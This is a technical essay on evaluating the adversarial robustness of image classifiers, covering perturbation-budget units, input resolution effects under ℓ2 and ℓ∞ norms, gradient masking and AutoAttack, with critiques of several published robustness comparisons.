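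*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) mentions "incorrect implementations" in DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, and avoids such errors by using the original source code and pretrained models. This guards against mistakes in rebuilding a network, but each developer's code has its own pixel scale, so units can still differ between models.

### How published comparisons state the budget

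Awad and colleagues give their budgets in whole brightness steps and explain that ε = 8 means 8/255, so the scale is clear. RobustBench's budget of 4/255 for ImageNet is equally clear. A decimal is easier to misread, and rounding can cause errors even when the scale is correct.

The AutoAttack page that *AutoAttackFix* replaced ranks 44 defences at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Six of them carry an asterisk because they were tested at ε = 0.031, the value in their original papers. That is 7.905/255, about a tenth of a brightness step less than the budget for the others.

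One of the six, a network by Cui and colleagues, ranks 15th with a robust accuracy of 53.57%. The next two, tested at the full 8/255, have 53.51% and 53.42%. Cui's network falls from 88.70% with no perturbation to 53.57% at 7.905/255, an average of 4.4 points per 1/255. If it loses accuracy at a similar rate near the limit, testing it at the full 8/255 would lower its accuracy by about 0.4 points, enough to put it behind both. The page discloses the difference in budget, but the ranking isn't adjusted for it.

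*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) compares three architectures with ε from 0.001 to 0.5. The paper does not give the pixel scale or mention normalisation. Something seems to have gone wrong, because MobileNet's lowest accuracy on MNIST is 10.22% under FGSM but 69.62% under PGD.

If pixels range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. The FGSM result is consistent with this limit, and PGD should have lowered accuracy at least about as much. A step size that did not grow with the budget would explain the gap between the two attacks, since ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 0.08 even if the budget is 0.5. John and Behmanush's description of PGD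 gives no step size, so this is a guess. Without the pixel scale and the step size, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the three architectures comes from the attack's settings.

### Tests that expose a mistake

The most direct test compares the adversarial images with the originals. One takes both after the crop, converts them to pixels from 0 to 255 and finds the largest absolute difference. It is important to do this in code that is independent of the attack, because an attack that works on normalised values will report that it kept to its budget, in its own units. For an intended budget of 4/255, the result points to the likely cause:

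| Largest change, in brightness steps | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 4 | None; the budget is correct |
| 2 | The attack applied ε to values from −1 to 1 |
| About 0.9 | The attack applied ε after ImageNet normalisation |
| About 0.016 | The attack applied ε to values from 0 to 255 |
| Often above 100 | The attack clipped normalised values at 0 and 1, or the user entered 4 instead of 4/255 |

Other values below 4 often mean that the steps are too short. In that case, if the attack starts from the original image, the largest change equals the number of steps times the step size. In 8-bit files the values in the first four rows are 4, 2, 1 and 0, so it helps to measure the images before and after saving. One should also leave out images that the attack returned unchanged. Foolbox, for instance, does not attack an image that the model already misclassifies, according to its *FAQ*.

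For FGSM and PGD, a few images per model are enough, because nearly every attacked image should reach the limit. The test therefore takes little compute, even for 300 models. It has to cover all of them, since a unit mistake may affect only the models from one library.

A second test runs the attack with ε = 0, which should return the original images and exactly the clean accuracy. Foolbox's introductory example includes 0.0 in its list of budgets. If accuracy drops, something other than the perturbation is changing the image or the model, such as clipping to the wrong range, a second normalisation, swapped channels, or a network left in training mode. This test cannot detect a budget on the wrong scale, because zero is the same in all units, so it does not replace measuring the largest change.

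The last test is to load the saved adversarial images into the wrapped model, without resizing or cropping them again, and compare the robust accuracy with the figure from the attack run. If the model classifies more of the reloaded images correctly, either rounding or compression has weakened the perturbations, or the two runs prepare their inputs differently. Foolbox lists different preprocessing as a likely reason when a supposedly successful adversarial image does not fool the model, and recommends comparing the logits that the library and the user's own code produce for the same image. Comparing them first on an unattacked image separates the two explanations, because a difference there comes from the preprocessing and not from the saved file.

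## Comparing models with different input resolutions

Even when every model takes pixels from 0 to 1 and every attack keeps to the same ε, the models may take images of different sizes. What this does to the test depends on the norm. A square image with s pixels a side has n = 3s² values. If an attacker changes each of them by the same amount a, then

‖δ‖∞ = a

‖δ‖₂ = a · √n = a · s · √3.

If a perturbation changes every value in an image by the same amount, its ℓ∞ norm is the same at any resolution, while its ℓ2 norm grows in proportion to the image's side length. An ℓ2 budget of ε allows a root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change per value) of up to ε/√n, where n is the number of values in the image, so the allowed change shrinks as the image grows.

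| Pixels a side | Values | ℓ2 size of a change of 4/255 everywhere | RMS change under an ℓ2 budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 49,152 | 3.5 | 3.5/255 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 2.0/255 |
| 336 | 338,688 | 9.1 | 1.3/255 |
| 384 | 442,368 | 10.4 | 1.2/255 |

A single ℓ2 budget for all models therefore tends to favour those with large inputs. For example, suppose f is a network for 224-pixel images, and a second network, h, takes 448-pixel images, replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average, and passes the result to f. On a photograph enlarged by repeating every pixel, h gives the same answer as f. Suppose the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools f has length d. The smallest one that fools h produces the same change in the block averages by changing all four pixels of a block equally. The sum of squares is then four times as large, so the length is 2d. In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest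 perturbation is the same size for both networks. Adding the averaging step therefore makes f look twice as robust under ℓ2 but no more robust under ℓ∞.

### Three ways to run the comparison

The simplest procedure is to attack each model's preprocessed input at its native resolution. This needs no extra code, but the attacker can change 150,528 values on a 224-pixel model and 442,368 on a 384-pixel model, so the search spaces are not fully comparable. Larger inputs also take more compute. A convolutional network needs about 2.9 times as many operations at 384 pixels as at 224, and the increase is usually greater for a transformer.

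Croce and colleagues concede this point but still use one ℓ∞ budget for every ImageNet model in RobustBench, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value independently. Changing one pixel by 4/255 doesn't reduce how much the others can change, whereas all pixels share a single ℓ2 budget. They set an ℓ2 budget, 0.5, only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the problem does not arise because every image is 32 × 32 pixels.

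An ℓ∞ attacker is at least as strong with a larger input, and may well be stronger. Bilinear enlargement makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so enlarging a perturbation never increases its ℓ∞ size. An attacker on a 384-pixel model can therefore use an enlarged version of every perturbation permitted at 224 pixels, as well as finer patterns that a 224-pixel input can't represent.

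The second procedure is to attack one common source image, for example a 384-pixel crop, and let each model's wrapper resize it. If R is the resizing step, the attack runs on g(x) = f(R(x)). Bilinear and bicubic resizing are linear, so R is a matrix, and the chain rule gives the gradient at the source image:

∇ₓL = Rᵀ ∇ᵤL, where u = Rx.

Every model now has the same n and the same set of permitted images, so a given budget in either norm allows the same perturbations for all of them. In the example above, f would need an averaging step to accept the 448-pixel source. Adding that step turns f into h, so the two would be equally robust in both norms.

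This procedure takes more work because Pillow does not compute gradients. The researcher has to replace its resizing with a function from PyTorch or TensorFlow and check the clean accuracy again. The result also depends on the size of the source image. If the source is smaller than a model's input, the attacker can only produce coarse patterns on that model. If it is larger, resizing averages away some of the finest patterns, although the attacker can avoid most of this loss by changing neighbouring pixels together. With an ℓ∞ budget and a source as large as the largest input, the results should therefore be close to those of attacks at each model's own size, so the extra work is useful mainly for ℓ2 budgets.

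Finally, one can compare only models with the same input size. This avoids the problem but biases the sample. Developers often give their most accurate networks larger inputs, so restricting the sample to 224 pixels excludes some of the most accurate models. Running every model at 224 pixels would keep them all, but it has the drawbacks of a uniform pipeline. Vision transformers trained at another size would also need their position embeddings, the learned numbers that encode where each patch lies, interpolated to the new grid.

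### Higher test resolution and robust accuracy

Three experiments seem to disagree on whether larger inputs make a model easier to attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained vision transformers and ConvNeXts, a modern family of convolutional networks, on 224-pixel images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then tested the models at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without further training.

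All the models reached their highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288 pixels, even though the attacker had more values to change. Under AutoAttack, the gains over 224 pixels ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points. Robust accuracy fell at larger sizes. Singh and colleagues note in their slides that it fell less steeply for models whose first layers are overlapping convolutions than for those that cut the image into separate patches.

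The table gives the accuracy of their large ConvNeXt, in per cent, at five sizes and five budgets.

| ℓ∞ budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

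Most of the gain at 4/255 comes from better accuracy on clean images. Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is 73.9% at 224 pixels, 74.5% at 256 and 73.3% at 320, so the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack hardly changes. At 8/255, this share falls from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 36.1% at 320. Singh and colleagues say the reversal occurs because, at high resolution, the attack gains strength with the budget faster than clean accuracy improves.

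They chose each model's best input size using the same 5,000 images on which they report the gains, which slightly inflates those gains. Still, a difference of about one point is enough to change the order of a leaderboard. The four most robust models in their comparison at 224 pixels score between 55.82% and 56.28%, and moving the large ConvNeXt to 256 pixels adds 1.2 points without changing its weights.

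For ℓ2 attacks, Singh and colleagues raised the budget in proportion to the image's side length, from 2 at 224 pixels to 3.4 at 384, which keeps the permitted RMS change constant. The gains from higher resolution then became marginal. They point out that this rule is also open to dispute, because an attacker doesn't have to spread the budget evenly. An ℓ2 budget of ε is enough to switch ε² values from 0 to 1, so their rule allows four such changes at 224 pixels and eleven at 384. A fixed budget would keep that number constant but lower the permitted RMS change as the image grows, so no ℓ2 rule keeps both constant.

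### Networks trained at different sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained separate networks for each size to recognise the kind of seed, the dish or the generator.

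For every dataset and size, they combined four architectures with four treatments, for a total of 64 models per dataset. The treatments were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two that clean the image before classification, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. Their attack was a form of PGD that took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the prediction changed. Its budget was so large that it never limited the attack.

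The paper scores each model by the mean squared error, MSE = ‖δ‖₂²/n, that an attacker needs to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the input size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the score of the most robust model fell about sixfold on food images and more than twentyfold on generated images. The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input grows.

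However, MSE measures the mean squared change per input value, and the ℓ2 distance is √(n · MSE), where n is the number of input values. The published scores of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 are less uniform when converted to ℓ2 distances.

| Pixels a side | Food: RMS change | Food: ℓ2 distance | Generated pictures: RMS change | Generated pictures: ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 | 1.8/255 | 0.80 |
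| 128 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 | 0.73/255 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 | 0.25/255 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 | 0.12/255 | 0.32 |

On food, the 400-pixel network tolerates less than half as much change per value as the 64-pixel network, but more than twice the ℓ2 distance. Two researchers could therefore report opposite trends from the same attacks if only one of them divides by n.

On generated pictures, the network becomes easier to attack by either measure. A plausible reason is that the generators leave different faint, fine-grained traces in their pictures, which shrinking removes. A network trained on 400-pixel pictures can learn to use these traces, which tiny changes can destroy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suspect that size matters more where the classifier relies on weak cues.

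For one of the four architectures, the experiment varied how much detail the picture contained, but not the size of the network's input. That architecture uses the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, and resizes every picture to 224 pixels first.

### The same network attacked at two resolutions

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, kept both the network and the picture fixed. The task was out-of-distribution detection, or recognising images that do not belong to the kind of data a model was trained on. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from those of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes. The pipeline enlarges the images from 32 pixels a side to the 384 that the transformer takes.

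Fort attacked either the 442,368 values of the enlarged image or the 3,072 values of the small one. The second attack, which differentiates through the enlargement, is the common-source procedure. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one, was 97.98% before the attack, where 50% is guessing. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, it fell to 93.11% when Fort attacked the small images and to 41.33% when he attacked the enlarged ones. With a different detection score, AUROC fell from 97.11% to 90.13% and 71.84%, respectively.

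The resolution experiment used as few as 32 attacked images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 52 points is far too large to be sampling error. The direction of the gap follows from the geometry, since every permitted change to the small image becomes a permitted change to the large one. The experiment shows how large the gap is. It also shows that a common source can hide much of a model's vulnerability, since the detector looks almost immune with a 32-pixel source even though its weights are the same.

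### Why the results differ

A larger input can contain more detail from the photograph, which helps the classifier, but it always gives the attacker more values to change. Fort added values without adding detail, so only the attacker benefited. Singh and colleagues added both, but a 288-pixel image has only 1.65 times as many values as a 224-pixel one. They also measured robust accuracy over all images, so the score rises when the model classifies more unattacked images correctly.

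Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues increased the number of input values 39-fold and scored only images the model had classified correctly, so better clean accuracy could not raise the score. When they plotted errors over all images instead, the larger networks could still be more accurate at very small perturbations, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' result at small budgets.

For downloaded ImageNet models, the balance also depends on the size of the original photographs. Many are about 500 by 375 pixels, so the input to a 384-pixel model is often a slightly enlarged picture. Raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels adds real detail, but a further increase to 512 mostly adds interpolated values, which is closer to Fort's experiment.

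Some researchers explain the vulnerability of large inputs with a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate. Suppose the images of a class spread over the cube of all possible images with a density of at most U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random image of the class is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with a probability of at least

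1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This bound depends on the number of values, n, only if one fixes the MSE, γ, instead of the distance. Then ε² = nγ, and for a constant U the bound approaches 1 as n grows. So the theorem, too, links vulnerability to image size only when one measures the change per value.

The theorem also needs U to stay moderate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy at sizes from 32 to 96 pixels and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with n, so the density must grow at least as fast. With their estimates, the lower bound on the probability is below zero and therefore uninformative. Their results at four sizes describe particular networks and datasets, and nobody can yet derive them from geometry alone.

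### The correlation between accuracy and ℓ2 distance

The choice of measure matters for the best-known result of Linsley and colleagues because their score is a plain ℓ2 distance. They drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, one per class, and used native preprocessing for each of their 283 networks. On every image they ran three-step ℓ2 PGD inside a binary search over budgets from 0.001 to 10. At each step of the search, the midpoint of the current range becomes the new upper limit if the attack succeeds there, or the new lower limit if it fails. The search ends when the limits nearly meet.

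A model's perturbation tolerance is the average distance between the original and attacked images. Across the models, tolerance had a rank correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so more accurate models tended to have higher tolerance. Linsley and colleagues concluded that the growth of networks and datasets has partly protected models against attack. Researchers disagree more widely about how accuracy relates to robustness.

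Linsley and colleagues' most accurate network, a vision transformer called EVA giant with an accuracy of 89.57%, takes 336-pixel images. If it tolerates the same RMS change as a 224-pixel model, its ℓ2 tolerance is 336/224 = 1.5 times as high. They report that its ℓ2 tolerance rivals that of their adversarially trained ResNet-50s. If those take 224-pixel images, as is usual, EVA giant tolerates only two-thirds as much RMS change as they do at the same ℓ2 tolerance.

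The real effect of input size may be smaller than a factor of 1.5. An increase from 256 to 400 pixels is slightly larger than one from 224 to 336, but in the food experiment it raised the ℓ2 distance by only 27% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 42% for the standard one. Even so, several of the families Linsley and colleagues tested, including DeiT, Swin and XCiT, come in 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions, and the larger version is usually more accurate. Their list of models gives the number of versions per family but not the input sizes.

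Size is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. If accuracy A and tolerance T were connected only through input size S, then, at least for linear relations, their correlation would be the product of two others:

r(A,T) = r(A,S) · r(S,T).

Neither factor can exceed 1, so both would have to be at least 0.70. Models with 224-pixel inputs already cover a wide range of accuracy, so this seems a lot to ask. A partial correlation estimates what remains once size is taken into account:

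r(A,T | S) = (r(A,T) − r(A,S) · r(S,T)) / √((1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(S,T)²)).

If r(A,S) and r(S,T) were both 0.5, for example, the 0.70 would fall to 0.60. If they were both 0.7, it would fall to 0.41. The input sizes are public, so anyone with the 283 tolerances could, without running new attacks, calculate the actual figure or divide each tolerance by √n and rerank the models.

The units of the published distances are also unclear. The search allowed budgets up to 10, yet Linsley and colleagues report an average tolerance of 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 14.69 for one trained to rely on the image regions that people find informative. An average distance can't exceed the largest permitted one if both use the same scale. Either the budget and the distance have different units, or the search went beyond 10 for some models.

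Multiplying every model's distances by the same unknown factor would leave a rank correlation unchanged. But if the distances were measured on normalised values, the factor differs between models. A model whose inputs are normalised with a standard deviation of 0.5 would appear to tolerate less than half as large a perturbation as an equally robust model that uses ImageNet's constants.

### The ℓ∞ replication

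Linsley and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ PGD, where the factor √n does not arise. They say in the main text that the pattern replicated, with a correlation of 0.72. If this is the correlation between accuracy and ℓ∞ tolerance, the scaling of the ℓ2 norm can't explain the pattern. Larger inputs also give an ℓ∞ attacker more pixels to change, which should, if anything, lower the tolerance of large-input models.

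Their appendix, however, describes 0.72 as the correlation between ℓ2 tolerance and ℓ∞ tolerance. That would say much less about accuracy. Given correlations of 0.70 between accuracy and ℓ2 tolerance and 0.72 between the two tolerances, the third correlation can lie anywhere from

0.70 × 0.72 − √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.01

to almost 1. The accompanying plot has a caption stating that ℓ∞ tolerance rises with accuracy, so the relation is presumably positive, but its strength is uncertain. The replication therefore answers part of the objection about input size, and how large a part depends on which description of 0.72 is right.

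Linsley and colleagues also ran the C&W attack on 100 of the models and 100 images, and the resulting tolerances correlated at 0.71 with those from PGD. This eases the concern that three steps of PGD are too few for some models, but it doesn't help with the problem of input size, since both of their attacks measure ℓ2 distance.

Accuracy may also affect measured tolerance in a way that changing the norm would not fix. The published search procedure counts an attack as successful whenever the prediction differs from the correct label, and it doesn't exclude images the model already misclassifies. Every budget succeeds on such an image, so the search runs down to its lower limit and records a distance close to zero. If the code works as printed, a model's average tolerance is roughly its accuracy multiplied by its average tolerance on the images it classifies correctly. EVA giant would then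 score 1.28 times as high as a model with 70% accuracy and the same tolerance on correctly classified images. If the other model takes 224-pixel images and both tolerate the same RMS change on correctly classified images, EVA giant would score 1.9 times as high. Averaging only over correctly classified images would remove the effect of accuracy, and dividing by √n would remove the effect of resolution.

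## Checking that the attack works on every model

Even with correct inputs and equal budgets, an attack can come close to the worst case on one model and fall far short of it on another, which then looks more robust than it is. Specialists make this mistake with their own models. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from papers that proposed defences, and robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

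A frequent cause of attack failure is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients vanish or point the attack in unhelpful directions, so it misses adversarial images that exist within the budget. Some defences cause this by design, but an ordinary training recipe can also cause it by accident. Accidental masking is the greater worry in a general model zoo, where nobody expects a defence.

### How a large margin shrinks the gradient

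PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and let m be the margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one. Then

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

∇ₓL = −∇ₓm / (1 + eᵐ).

The attack needs ∇ₓm, the direction in which the margin changes fastest, but the loss multiplies it by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Near a margin of 17, it underflows to zero in half precision, the 16-bit format many people use to speed up large networks, because the smallest positive number in that format is about 0.00000006 and anything below half of that rounds to zero. If the attack averages the loss over a batch of 64 images, it also divides each gradient by 64, and the underflow starts near a margin of 13.

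Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, can store much smaller numbers, but at the same margin, near 17, p rounds to 1, so software that computes 1 − p by subtraction gets zero. The attack then loses the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit and keeps only the part that raises the wrong one.

More classes delay the effect. If 999 wrong classes all have logits 10 below the correct one, their small probabilities add up, and 1 − p is 0.04 instead of the 0.00005 it would be with a single wrong class. Most real networks lie between these two cases, with a few plausible wrong classes and many implausible ones.

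The margin depends on the scale of the logits, which does not measure robustness. Multiplying every logit by 10 turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 10 but changes no predictions, so the rescaled network is as robust as the original. Yet its cross-entropy gradient is nearly 600 times smaller, even though its margin changes ten times as fast with the image.

### When the sign of the gradient is enough

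FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.00005 changes the input as much as an entry of 0.27. A small gradient therefore doesn't weaken these attacks by itself. ℓ2 PGD usually divides the gradient by its length, which also keeps a small gradient from shrinking the step.

Taking the sign of the gradient no longer helps once an entry is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel doesn't change. Entries for pixels with little influence on the margin underflow first, so at first the attack can still change the other pixels. When all entries are zero, PGD without a random start returns the original image. With a random start, PGD stays at the random starting point if the margin is large everywhere within the budget.

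Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a model's logits can weaken an attack. They ran 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 0.031 on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's predictions, but it was enough to make the attack work.

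The sign of the gradient also doesn't help when the gradient is large but points in the wrong direction. If the loss is jagged, the gradient at the original image doesn't reliably predict the loss a few brightness steps away. This affects FGSM most because it computes the gradient only once.

### How AutoAttack's four parts respond

Plain PGD keeps one step size throughout, while the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack adjust it as they run. Each starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 of its 100 steps, then more often. It halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising.

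The first version maximises cross-entropy and can therefore still fail on a network with large logits. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for such networks, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct logit, the maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 12, 2 and −1 with the first class correct, DLR is −10/13, or −0.77. Multiplying all three by 10 gives −100/130, the same value, while the cross-entropy factor 1 − p falls from 0.00005 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. DLR lies between −1 and 0 as long as the prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong.

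The loss in the C&W attack is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It does not vanish at large margins either, but it still scales with the logits. Across their comparison, Croce and Hein found DLR more stable. The C&W loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which replaces the best wrong class with a fixed class t and adjusts the denominator. It runs this targeted attack once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it can fail when targeting another class would have succeeded. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues, robust accuracy was 32.0% under untargeted DLR and 27.7% under targeted DLR. This network shows no sign of severe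 masking, so an untargeted attack can overestimate robustness by several percentage points even on ordinary models.

FAB, the third part, also uses gradients, but of the logits rather than a loss. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and looks for the nearest point on it. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps a change if the scores move toward a misclassification, so zero or misleading gradients do not affect it.

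The table shows the percentage accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each part of the attack in Croce and Hein's tests. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the first three networks and 0.031 for the last two.

| Network by | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
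| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point on the first network, which is adversarially trained. On each of the other four, at least one attack is far off. Ranking the five networks by cross-entropy PGD alone would put Pang's network first, with 89.48%, although targeted DLR succeeds on every image that network classifies correctly.

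### The A1 recipe in a zoo of 326 models

Hesse and colleagues attack every model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, both on the cross-entropy loss and with ε = 8/255. If A is the clean accuracy, and F and G are the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, the score is the geometric mean of the two relative accuracies:

AR = √( (F/A) · (G/A) ).

A score of 1 means that neither attack changed the accuracy, and 0 means that at least one of them broke every image.

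Hesse and colleagues' model zoo includes networks trained with three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, from a 2021 paper by Wightman and colleagues on improving ResNets. The recipes combine stronger data augmentation, newer optimisers and a different loss, and run for 600, 300 and 100 epochs (passes through the training images). None uses adversarial training. Even so, the 19 A1 networks score 0.47 on average, close to the 0.52 of the 11 adversarially trained networks. Hesse and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on their models and list the results of both attacks.

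| Comparison | Models per group | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → adversarially trained | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Standard → A1 | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Standard → A2 | 19 | 0.12 → 0.41 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Standard → A3 | 19 | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Standard → self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Standard → semi-supervised | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
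| Standard → vision-language | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

The first two rows come from different sets of models, so 0.47 and 0.52 are not a comparison of A1 and adversarial training on the same architectures. But 0.47 and 0.05 are both for the same 19 networks, so differences in architecture cannot explain the drop.

The FGSM part of the score cannot explain it alone either. Even if FGSM had changed none of the correct predictions, a score of 0.47 would require PGD to leave at least 22% (0.47²) of them intact, whereas AutoAttack leaves 5%. Ten steps of PGD therefore missed adversarial images for a large share of the photographs on these networks.

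Hesse and colleagues suggest that the improved training moves the decision boundaries further from the images. The AutoAttack result contradicts this explanation of the 0.47, because a boundary lies within AutoAttack's perturbation budget for about 95% of the images that the networks classify correctly.

### AutoAttack's budget and the missing projection

The adversarially trained networks changed in the opposite direction, from 0.52 to 0.68. A stronger attack with the same perturbation budget can't leave more images correctly classified, so the budgets were probably different. Hesse and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD but none for AutoAttack. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

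Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts provide a check on this guess. Hesse and colleagues list one with a clean accuracy of 0.76 and an AutoAttack score of 0.72. In Singh and colleagues' own tests, their large ConvNeXt had almost the same clean accuracy and kept 0.74 of it at 4/255 and 0.40 at 8/255. The score of 0.72 fits a budget of 4/255 and is far from what 8/255 should give.

If AutoAttack's budget was half as large, the case against the A1 score is stronger. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so the A1 networks' true relative robustness at 8/255 is at most about 0.05. The two columns would also differ in budget, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of a better attack. For the adversarially trained networks, the smaller budget would have raised the score by more than the stronger attack lowered it.

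The scores also indicate whether the code that produced them applies the projection missing from the printed PGD formula. Without the projection, the perturbation could reach 80/255. By the same calculation as before, a score of 0.52 is possible only if at least 27% of the adversarially trained networks' correct predictions survived PGD. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt already lost 60% of its correct answers at 8/255, so hardly any should survive at 80/255. The code therefore almost certainly limits the perturbation, as PGD in Torchattacks does.

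The attack code can also omit the projection. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents an attack whose perturbations reached 160/255, although the intended limit was 8/255. The defence it seemed to break kept some robustness once the attack stayed within the limit. Measuring the largest pixel change catches this mistake as well.

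### Does the training loss explain the gap?

Most classifiers are trained with softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between logits. The A recipes use binary cross-entropy, which treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question, so each logit has to be right on its own. The attacks maximise softmax cross-entropy, which these networks were never trained on. If binary cross-entropy leads to larger margins or a less useful softmax gradient, PGD would be weaker against them.

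This is a hypothesis, and there are two reasons for caution. The first is the number of classes. A network trained this way might give the correct class a logit of 3, a "yes" probability of 95%, and every wrong class a logit of −7, a probability of 0.1%. The margin is 10, but with 999 wrong classes 1 − p is still 0.04, so the gradient is far from underflowing. The margins would have to be much larger, or the gradient would have to fail in some other way.

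Second, the three recipes' scores rise with the length of training, from 0.32 to 0.41 and 0.47, while AutoAttack gives 0.05 for each. All three share this kind of loss, so the loss alone does not explain the rise. Longer training may widen the margins further, or the data augmentation may also contribute.

Dividing the A1 networks' logits by 10 and repeating PGD would test the first mechanism. If the score stays at 0.47, the scale of the logits is not the cause, and the next test would be PGD with the DLR loss. Separating the effect of the training loss from that of the rest of the recipe would require retraining the same networks with softmax cross-entropy and leaving everything else unchanged.

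### The case for keeping the weaker attacks

Hesse and colleagues deliberately chose FGSM and PGD over AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below an accuracy of 0.1. The mean score across all the models drops from 0.2 to 0.04, and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The smaller standard deviation matters for QUBA, their combined ranking, because QUBA measures each quality in standard deviations from the mean.

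An adversarially trained network that scores 0.52 under the original protocol is 2.9 standard deviations above average. Under AutoAttack it scores 0.68, which is 21 standard deviations above average. Adversarial robustness has one-eighteenth of the total weight in QUBA, so its contribution to the network's overall score rises from 0.16 to about 1.2, more than the best overall score under the original protocol (1.08). Unsurprisingly, all five leaders are adversarially trained when AutoAttack supplies the robustness score.

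*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues, 2021) argues that AutoAttack changes images so much that a detector can easily spot them, and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters for a system that screens its inputs, but the threat model here has no detector. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget.

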